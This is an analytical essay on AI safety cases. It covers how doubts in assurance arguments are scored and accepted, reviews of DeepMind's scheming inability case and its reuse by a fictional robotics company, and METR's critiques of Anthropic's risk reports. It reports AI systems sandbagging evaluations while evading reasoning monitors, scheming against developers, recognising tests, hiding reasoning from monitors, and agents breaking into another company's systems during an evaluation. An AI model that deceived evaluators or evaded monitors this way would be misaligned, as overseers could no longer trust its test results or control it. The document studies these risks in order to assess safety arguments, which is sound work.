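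It would be hard to justify 99.3% rather than 98% for a claim about whether executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day. Yet multiplying 98% for every component gives only 87%. The calculation also covers only a fragment of the case, and Barrett's team notes that even 95% may be far too low where the harm could be severe.

When doubts are summed, a more thorough case can score worse because every extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the resulting confidence where several small steps are better justified than one large one, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make cases hard to compare. The sum has one advantage over the i|n score used in eliminative argumentation, because it stays the same when a 1% doubt is split into two of 0.5%.

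Both teams conclude that developers should put little trust in the absolute number and instead use it to compare versions of a case or find its weak points. Practitioners are even more sceptical. Of the 19 whose interviews Barrett's team cites, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. While the detection doubt is open, the claims above it are unsupported, and Barrett's team regards any probability attached to them as meaningless.

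### What it takes to accept a residual risk

If developers can neither refute a doubt nor remove its cause, they may still be able to accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby ask them to consider what faults the doubt might conceal, how often those faults would cause failures and how bad the failures would be, all in the worst case. The developers then place the risk in one of three levels:

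- **Significant:** the doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own. Nobody may accept it, and the developers must eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold on its own, but many like it could add up to something above it. Developers have to limit their number, because ten might be acceptable and a hundred might not.
- **Negligible:** even all the doubts of this kind together are below the threshold.

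At the final assessment, the only doubts left should be negligible or minor, and the developers should have kept the total of the minor ones under control. Experts set the threshold and record their reasons.

Bloomfield and Rushby also sort residual doubts by where they arise. A *deductiveness* doubt is about a gap in the reasoning, such as the possibility of a third fault in a system built to survive two. An *evidential* doubt is a small weakness that affects many pieces of evidence. For example, people who review hundreds of alarms from a code-checking program may misjudge some of them. An *interior* doubt is about a step that looks deductive but may not hold in this particular case. Developers can sometimes accept an interior doubt if only the written justification is unconvincing, but they have to investigate if the step itself might be wrong. The probability that the top claim is false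 is at most the sum of the probabilities of the three kinds of doubt, by the same reasoning as before.

Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a fourth category, *contextual* doubt, for things outside the developer's control, such as what attackers will be able to do next year. The category may not be necessary, since Bloomfield and Rushby count a third fault, which also comes from the outside world, as a gap in the reasoning. But it could be a useful reminder for AI, where the surroundings change quickly.

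### Monitoring for attacks that nobody can describe

When Barrett's team tried to apply these rules to the detection doubt, they thought the doubt was probably right, because attackers work hard to stay hidden and have sometimes succeeded for a long time, as with the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware. For the sake of the exercise, they assumed that monitoring would eventually find every attack but might take longer than a day, and that this remaining doubt was minor. To accept the remaining doubt, experts would have to estimate how likely a novel attack was to go unnoticed for more than a day and how much harm it could do.

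But the template relies on monitoring because nobody knows what the novel attacks will be, so developers can't assess them in advance. To justify the monitoring's weaknesses, they have to make that assessment anyway. Barrett and colleagues expect the same problem with other kinds of AI risk. They suggest arguing that there is enough resilience to withstand surprises, but don't develop the idea.

Part of the assessment can be done without knowing the attack. Records of past attacks give a rough idea of how long new ones stay hidden, although AI could change that. A developer can release a model to a few customers first, which limits how many people could misuse it before anyone notices. Taking the system offline helps only if the developer still controls it. Goemans and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for an open-source model, because people can copy and share it.

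None of this establishes a maximum for the damage. The example includes a claim that a novel attack using AI would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because no past novel attack caused more in the seven days after its detection. That record leaves out harm done before detection, which is what the detection doubt is about, and it covers attacks made without the AI system. If nobody can show that the risk is below the threshold, there are no grounds for calling it minor, and the doubt still blocks the case. A developer could still decide to release the model, but the safety case would not support that decision.

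### Do developers still claim inability?

For the strongest models, the answer by September 2026 was no. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", its term for this level of ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a version with 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

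OpenAI therefore bases its argument on safeguards, alignment and monitoring. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that detect misuse, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It also monitors the model's reasoning and actions. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 8.5% of attempts for the other safeguards to stop.

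Anthropic had made a similar change that April, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic later wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It then released the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In Fable 5, classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Fable 5 is in a sense incapable, but only because of the classifiers, whereas the 2024 template requires a model to be incapable without any safeguards.

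Developers still argue from inability when they decide how strong safeguards should be. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Likewise, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" rather than "Critical". Both judgements need evidence that the tests did not understate the model's ability, so the template's doubts about testing apply to them.

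The template's central claim is false for Astra, and resolving the other doubts would not make it true. Once a model has shown the dangerous ability, it no longer matters whether the evaluators chose easy tasks or had poor training data. Doubts about slow monitoring and reluctant executives become more important, because a control argument depends on fast monitoring and on executives who are willing to act.

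There is now a little evidence about the executives. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused certain training runs for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. That response counts somewhat against the shutdown doubt, but delaying an unreleased model costs less than withdrawing one that customers already use. The incident also falls outside the template, which covers people misusing a released model, because the agents did the harm themselves before any release and without a malicious user.

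The defeater about scheming, which the panel of model instances rated at only 19%, also looks more serious now. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its reasoning, at least when testers push it to evade them. This does not show that Astra would do so unprompted or could resist fine-tuning, and OpenAI also found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. But a developer who wants to use a low test score to show inability now needs good evidence that the model was really trying.

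## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case: an outside review and a rebuilt argument

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case about scheming. A model schemes if it deliberately and covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, even with bad aims, was not capable enough to do severe harm by scheming while people used it inside the company. This is an inability argument, like the one in the cyber template, and DeepMind did not try to show that the model had good aims. Outsiders reviewed the case in April 2026. In August, a second team with some of the same members tried to reuse it for a fictional robotics company.

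### Two capabilities, at least one missing

The argument depends on two capabilities. *Stealth* is the ability to get round oversight without anyone noticing. *Situational awareness* is the ability to work out relevant facts about one's own deployment and use them. DeepMind considered how a scheming model could do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or human decisions. It argued that any of these would require basic situational awareness and as much stealth as the most skilled humans have.

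Write H for "the model does severe harm by scheming", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then:

1. H implies (S and A).
2. Either S is false or A is false.
3. Therefore H is false.

For line 1, DeepMind cited published work on scheming and compared AI systems with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. For line 2, it relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It compared the model's stealth scores with human scores and set a pass mark for situational awareness. It also published the tests and listed objections to its own argument.

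### Six reviewers and twenty doubts

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged the case by the standards of Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Stephen Barrett, who had earlier tried the method on the cyber template, led the work. The team also included Robin Bloomfield, who had helped invent the method.

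The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, unlike the research organisation METR when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Before the project started, DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim, and it had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already noted. The number of new doubts is probably a little lower than ten. The reviewers count as new the doubt that DeepMind chose the pass mark for situational awareness arbitrarily, yet elsewhere they quote DeepMind's own description of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". The ten that DeepMind had noted include the same worry twice, once for each capability: that test results may understate the model's ability.

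It is hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed to the findings. All six reviewers read the case and wrote down their doubts before the structured analysis began, and they report that many of their later findings were already evident then. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more. But all six had just studied Assurance 2.0, so their first reading doesn't show what they would have found without it. The weeks of structured work seem to have been most useful for attaching each doubt to a particular claim and suggesting what to do about it.

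### A top claim broader than its argument

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that AI model X, used in deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

The doubt is that the argument supporting the claim covers only scheming, while a model can also cause harm by mistake or by openly pursuing the wrong goal.

The reviewers found several mismatches between the diagram and the text. The diagram uses "could not", while DeepMind's abstract uses the weaker "almost certainly incapable". The diagram also has the placeholders X and Y, although the evidence is about particular models. DeepMind did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant use by its own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not define severe harm in the paper. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they chose a single incident that causes more than $1 billion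 of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The broad wording was apparently deliberate. The reviewers understood that DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims, and whether or not it was scheming. This makes the claim more coherent, but if oversight prevents the harm, the case is at least partly a control argument and holds only where the same oversight exists. The reviewers had noticed this confusion on their first reading, but listed it at the end among the points they had not had time to develop. It became the main difficulty for the robotics company.

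DeepMind could repair the argument by covering all the other routes to harm or by narrowing the claim. For example, it could claim that a named version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with specified tools and users, could not cause more than $1 billion of damage by scheming within the next four months. (DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within about that time.) Narrowing the claim does not make anyone safer, but it does stop a manager from relying on the case for protection against mistakes or misuse, which would need their own cases.

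### An either/or step

**The claim.** DeepMind argued that the model lacks stealth or lacks situational awareness, and that one gap is enough.

The doubt is that a model with only one of the capabilities might still do severe harm. If it has stealth but little situational awareness, its users may give it the information it lacks. If it has situational awareness but no stealth, it might do harm without hiding anything.

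The reviewers object to the either/or form, which guidance on structured safety cases discourages. But the form is logically sound here, because if severe harm really requires both capabilities, lacking either one rules it out. The two doubts apply better to line 1 of the argument, which states that both capabilities are necessary, and the reviewers themselves label them as doubts about that claim.

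The reviewers recommend requiring both branches, so that DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks stealth and also lacks situational awareness. That is the right repair if either capability alone is enough for severe harm. Line 1 would then become "H implies (S or A)", and only the absence of both S and A would rule out H.

The change raises the standard of proof. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, they can be 99% confident that it lacks at least one, but only 81% confident that it lacks both. In practice the judgements are not independent, because DeepMind used the same kind of test for each. Anything that makes such tests misleading could make both judgements wrong, so the either/or form gives less than 99% confidence.

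DeepMind might not need the full repair if it also narrowed the top claim. A model that does harm openly is not scheming, so the doubt about a model without stealth would no longer apply. Deciding how much of each capability is enough would be harder. DeepMind cited two works as showing an expert consensus that a model needs at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that the literature shows only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One of the two works also discusses alignment failures that don't require it.

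### Tests of a model, a claim about a system

**The claim.** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to do severe harm in deployment.

DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but in deployment the model is part of a larger system. The doubt is that this system may be more capable than the model alone.

The reviewers drew up their own description of such a system, with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and review results, the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools and the monitors that watch it. They say DeepMind's tests covered only the model at the centre, which is a slight overstatement. When Google ran tests from the same set on a later model, it added software to help the model reason and plan, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), but such software is still not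 the system that employees use.

The reviewers then asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison Good's confirmation measure uses. They answered in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Moderate |
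| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of tests. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, which would reveal little about its awareness. The reviewers consider only two of the five stealth tests really informative.

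The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from several angles, but that its output was "not directly useful". The table still helps to show the weakness, which is that DeepMind has reasonable evidence about how the model performs on these tasks but much less about what that performance means for deployment.

DeepMind could repair the argument by testing the whole deployed system or by limiting the claim to the model it tested. Limiting the claim is easy, but nobody deploys a model without surrounding software, so a decision-maker would still need an argument about the rest of the system. Testing the whole system would provide better evidence, but DeepMind would have to repeat the tests whenever the tools or permissions changed.

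### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's comparison with employees relies on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the diagram, the evidence for this is "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no examples in the paper, and nothing they would call formal threat modelling in support of the premise, only a short paragraph asserting it. They therefore looked for counter-examples and chose two:

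- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The losses in the United Kingdom alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into service. Within 45 minutes the code had sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

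Nobody in either case needed exceptional stealth. The faulty change went through a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

Whether this refutes the premise depends partly on what counts as severe. By the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, the CrowdStrike outage was severe and the Knight Capital loss was not. One exception refutes a claim that something cannot happen, so the CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as worded. DeepMind could reply that it meant a higher threshold. In another paper, its researchers describe severe harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society. The outage may fall short of that, but a premise with no definite threshold is very hard to test.

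The counter-examples are weaker against the conclusion that DeepMind drew from the premise, which is that a scheming AI system would need top human-level stealth. Because both events were accidents, they prove that one bad change can do enormous damage and that ordinary controls sometimes miss such a change, but not that the controls would miss a deliberate one, or how much skill that would take. In Pollock's terms, they undercut DeepMind's reason for the conclusion without rebutting the conclusion. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the claim about stealth is now unsupported.

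A better counter-example would involve somebody who meant to evade the controls. The reviewers mention one in passing but don't analyse it. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros after a trader hid unauthorised positions. To use this case against DeepMind, the reviewers would have to show that the trader was much worse at concealment than the best humans.

### Counter-cases

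The reviewers also wrote three *counter-cases*. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It can succeed even if the system is safe, because it is about the argument and does not predict harm. Listing defeaters helps reviewers find individual faults, and a counter-case can show how several of them combine.

One counter-case is that the test results can't support the conclusion. It has six grounds, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. The strongest is probably that DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but did nothing to rule it out. Without such a check, a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

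The reviewers also make a much broader argument, that systems able to cause severe harm typically need to be about as reliable as airliners, and that nobody can demonstrate such reliability by testing a system whose workings are opaque. This may well be true, but it would count against every frontier model whose developer relies mainly on tests, so it doesn't help much in judging the quality of DeepMind's case in particular. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

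The counter-case about human oversight is more specific to DeepMind. Its safety case depends on this oversight but never describes it in practical terms, such as who reviews the model's work, who can stop it and how quickly. AI systems also produce more output than people can realistically check. DeepMind could address part of this by publishing a description of its oversight or showing one to reviewers in confidence.

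In the last counter-case, the reviewers argue that product tests are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind the product. For example, a test result for one version of a model does not guarantee the same result for the next unless somebody controls and re-tests the changes. DeepMind had itself noted that economic pressure might weaken oversight, but it described no commitment or authority within the company that would resist that pressure.

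### Why listing its own doubts did not complete the case

DeepMind's openness about the weaknesses of its case made the review easier, and the reviewers praised it. But DeepMind had not refuted any of the ten doubts it noted, or accepted any with an assessment of the risk, so all ten still counted against the case. DeepMind wrote that the doubts were important but that it expected the case to hold for the near future.

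For example, DeepMind acknowledged that it had few human results to compare with the model's and that they were noisy, but it did not resolve this doubt. It could have refuted the doubt by testing many more people and showing that the comparison still held. Or it could have accepted the risk by estimating how far the scores might be wrong, explaining why an error of that size would not affect the conclusion, and naming who had accepted the risk.

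The reviewers assumed that DeepMind regarded its doubts as acceptable residual risks, but found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. They therefore declined to assess confidence in the top claim, because a confidence figure means little while defeaters are open.

### Was it meant to support a decision?

The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, but they were not sure it had. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers concluded that the case might have been exploratory research.

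If so, some of their criticisms are much weaker, because readers don't expect a research paper to include a hazard log or an estimate of remaining risk. The criticisms of the reasoning and evidence would still apply, because a research paper's conclusion can also go beyond what its argument supports.

Google's later documents suggest that it used the argument while still considering it exploratory. In November 2025, Google repeated that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm through the three kinds of sabotage. It called the approach exploratory and described its tests of a model's ability to do AI research as a more mature way to manage misalignment risk. Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that it had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain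 limited circumstances. Google's experts applied the argument to this finding and judged the tendency very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

Google made the approach more formal on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes stealth and situational awareness a "Tracked Capability Level", a new category for significant risks that may arise below the thresholds for severe ones. If a model reaches this level, Google assesses the residual risk before any external deployment or high-risk internal deployment. Google can accept the risk if safeguards have reduced it enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

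This partly fills the gap that the reviewers found, because there is now a rule for accepting the risk. But Google requires a safety case only for models that reach the higher, "critical" levels. It deems a model acceptable if it reaches neither these nor the lower levels, because such a model should lack the capabilities needed for a serious incident. This is an inability argument stated as a general rule, and it is only as reliable as the tests that place a model below those levels.

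### A robotics company inherits the case

Engineers often build a product's safety case partly from the safety cases for its components. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They mainly wanted to develop a way to check whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. As a trial, four people spent 12 weeks acting as staff of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

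The team found three obstacles to using DeepMind's case as it stood:

- DeepMind's claim is about use inside Google and assumes Google's oversight. RobotCorp would be buying the model without the oversight.
- DeepMind's claim covers only severe harm, which the reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp cannot tolerate a loss of more than $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty.
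- Neither DeepMind nor anyone else had resolved the doubts already recorded against the case.

Knight Capital's $460 million loss was too small to refute DeepMind's premise under the reviewers' definition, but it is 46 times RobotCorp's lower limit. When RobotCorp inherits the premise, the premise becomes the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause *unacceptable* harm, which the Knight Capital loss refutes. A component case can become false when a customer has a stricter standard, even if the component hasn't changed.

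### What the team withdrew

Barrett and colleagues kept DeepMind's inability argument as one of three branches about scheming and product code. They added a branch about physical limits on the robots, which the agent's code can't override, and another about checking the code before it goes into a product.

The reviewers withdrew an assumption inherited from DeepMind's case, that oversight works as well on an AI system as on human employees. DeepMind had attached no quantity to it, so no measurement could count for or against it. The reviewers dropped it because they could not prove it wrong, since an assumption that can't be tested provides no protection. They left it in the written case, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what happened.

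Its replacement is a testable claim. RobotCorp's engineers would plant harmful changes in the code and measure what share of them the checks prevent or detect. The share has to reach a target, E, with few enough false alarms for the developers to keep working. The checks must also withstand an opponent who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. The team has not yet given E a value or run the test. For now, the new claim is no better supported than the old assumption, but it is clear what evidence would support it.

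Ten doubts about oversight, several of them inherited from the review of DeepMind's case, fared differently after this change.

| What happened | Number | Subject of the doubt | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 4 | Whether human reviewers can keep up with the agent | The new argument doesn't assume that they can |
| Given claims of their own | 3 | Delay between detection and response; changes to the agent during the period covered; code in robots already sold | Each needs a separate answer |
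| Left untreated | 1 | Sandbagging | It belongs to the inability branch |
| Partly cancelled | 1 | Whether the approved requirements are themselves right | Other processes and the physical limits have to deal with this |
| Passed to another branch | 1 | How a missed fault could injure someone | The physical limits would have to fail too |

The doubt is "cancelled" rather than "refuted" because the team removed the claim that depended on human reviewers keeping up with the agent, and nobody showed that they can. Drone developers might similarly remove a claim about detecting aircraft in glare. Some of the worry could return in another form, because RobotCorp still wants two people to review every safety-relevant change, and they could miss things.

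The doubt about robots already sold is only partly resolved. Suspending the agent doesn't fix faulty code that customers are already using, so the team proposes to audit every affected product, recall some if necessary, and rely on the physical limits in the meantime. It acknowledges that this doesn't remove all the risk and leaves the rest to a later analysis of residual risk.

### A doubt that is fatal in one argument only

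Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, is the clearest example of a doubt whose importance depends on the argument it challenges. An inability argument rests on low test scores, so it has no other support if the model may have sandbagged. Barrett and colleagues rate this doubt as high in severity for the inability branch but "inapplicable" to the branches about controls. Checks on the code examine what the agent wrote, and a physical limit on a robot arm works the same way however clever the agent is.

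"Inapplicable" is slightly too strong. RobotCorp's engineers still have to decide how skilled an opponent to prepare for. If the agent is more skilled than the people who plant the test changes, the measured detection rate will be too high. The team reduces this risk by assuming a very capable opponent instead of relying on the agent's test scores. Sandbagging is therefore a much smaller problem for the controls than for the inability argument, but it could still matter.

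The main list for RobotCorp's case has 18 doubts. The team removed only one, by replacing the assumption it challenged. The other 17 remain at least partly unresolved, and nobody has formally accepted any of them as a residual risk. Thirteen of the 18 are about the inherited inability branch. They include doubts about undefined terms, the narrow range of the tests, and two of the five stealth tasks, where the comparison between the model's scores and human scores was the opposite of what DeepMind needed.

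The team says that a future version should drop the inability branch, and admits that it is inconsistent to call an argument flawed while keeping it to build confidence. Dropping the branch would cut the list of doubts from 18 to five. This would not make any system safer, but it would improve the case, which would no longer appear to have support that it lacks.

The five that would remain are not trivial. Two of them illustrate the range:

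- The checks on the code may share a weakness, so that a fault which gets past one gets past the others.
- Nobody has explained how the team arrived at its top claim, that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000.

The figures below that top claim don't yet add up either. The team allows a probability of 1 in 40,000 for all harm from scheming, then divides that harm into harm through product code and harm through the company's other systems. It has not decided how to split the probability between the two, but its claim about product code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the other systems.

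### A smaller decision

The team could not make a case for deploying the agent, so it changed the decision that the case had to support. The head of product development would now decide only whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence. RobotCorp could reverse that decision later, and a mistake would cost money without endangering anyone. An open case can be good enough here, because it only needs to show that a sound argument is possible if the evidence turns out well. But the team had not compared the cost of the controls with the benefit of faster programming, and a real manager would want that comparison.

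As in the review of DeepMind's case, nobody assessed confidence or residual risk. Barrett and colleagues considered RobotCorp's case too immature for this, and the evidence for every new control is still "to be gathered". The study therefore shows how people can reorganise inherited doubts, but not yet whether real evidence would support the new argument.

The team also looked for gaps beyond the doubts it had inherited, by comparing its case with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations. It found some that neither DeepMind nor the reviewers had listed. One was the loss of commercial secrets. Another was harm that a person and an AI system cause together, which the team had left to a separate case on misuse. People who reuse a safety case also inherit the limits of its scope, which are easier to overlook than its recorded doubts because nobody has marked them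 as problems.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply reusable safety cases, as makers of car and railway components do. Each case would state the conditions under which its claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. An inability case that assumed nothing about oversight would be especially useful, but the team expects such arguments to fail for the most capable models. A case that a model is safe anywhere because its aims are good would serve the same purpose, but the team knows of none. Until developers supply reusable cases, each customer has to design and justify its own controls.

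## Anthropic's risk reports: what became of METR's objections

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the catastrophic risk from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviews these reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

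Anthropic's risk reports are not formal assurance cases, though the August report comes close in places. Its section on misalignment has numbered claims and subclaims, and one of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves as a sideclaim about completeness. But Anthropic and METR do not generally use the term "defeater". METR writes about "issues" and "disagreements", and an unresolved one does not automatically block the conclusion. METR could question Anthropic at length and see unpublished evidence, unlike the outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's scheming case in April 2026.

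### October 2025: twelve issues left

The 2025 report covers sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft on 20 August, and the report and the review then went through several revisions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects the conclusion.

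An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version has 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones and no critical ones. Some of these 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of the original issues but doesn't say which, so readers can trace only a few. The table gives the main points and their outcomes, as recorded in METR's review.

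| Objection or question | Outcome |
|---|---|
| How far did training put pressure on the model's written reasoning? | Anthropic corrected its first answer and revised the report |
| How did Anthropic rule out a large jump in ability between models? | Anthropic described the evidence it had given METR but kept the figures private |
| The model might hide bad aims without ever reasoning about them in writing | Left standing (significant) |
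| The model might recognise alignment tests and behave well in them | Left standing (significant) |
| How complex would it be to sabotage safety research or poison training data? | Left standing (significant) |
| A model that is easy to trick may still be reliable at complex tasks | Left standing (minor) |

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning matters because monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out and still act on them. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its review would depend on, and Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the issue publicly in the system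 card for another model, Haiku 4.5.

The corrected answer made one of the remaining objections harder to dismiss. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that a strategy for hiding bad motives would have to arise without any written reasoning. METR thought such a strategy could arise that way, because concealment might come naturally to the model or training might have taught it, especially if there had been pressure on the reasoning. METR also thought the model might recognise a test just as easily.

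Under Assurance 2.0, Anthropic would have had to refute these doubts, repair the argument or accept the risk with a written reason. METR in effect supplied a reason to accept the risk for two of the three significant issues. It thought experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4 made serious trouble unlikely. That is sensible, but the point about limited abilities weakens with every more capable model. METR gave no such reason for the third issue, about the complexity of sabotage, although it called the point "potentially load-bearing". Anthropic's August 2026 report still lists a doubt about tests among its limitations, that evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it) "may be more prevalent than we believe".

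### Spring 2026: a conclusion that outran its evidence

The next report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised document it received on 3 March. METR (2026) contains both reviews and an appendix on the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to update its public text in line with the March document. This is a better record than the one from 2025, because readers can see the objections to the earlier text as well as those that remained after the revision.

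The February version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds several subclaims weak. METR agreed partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In the March version, METR still saw places where more analysis would improve the report.

In May, METR was harsher about a different argument in Anthropic's February risk report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". More fundamentally,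 METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research by itself.

METR wrote a second review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the text. Even with those changes, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) again found the support inadequate. An appendix records how the two reviews differ.

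METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its case was not good enough when it decided to release the model. Evidence gathered after a release can't justify the earlier decision to release, and a developer can't count on that evidence being reassuring next time.

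### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, partial acceleration was a central question. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold, revised since the previous risk report, that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than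 two".

METR's objection is strong. An estimate of 1.97 is almost as likely if the true factor is slightly above two as if it is slightly below, so by Good's confirmation measure it gives almost no support to either possibility. In Assurance 2.0, the claim that research had not yet doubled in speed would count as unsupported on that evidence. Anthropic did have some reason to think the factor was below two, since it suspected that its estimate was too high. But readers of the public sentence couldn't tell that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

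METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It disagrees about the warning sign, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main measure was an Anthropic index that combines results from many benchmarks. The table shows how fast models were improving compared with March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

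| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
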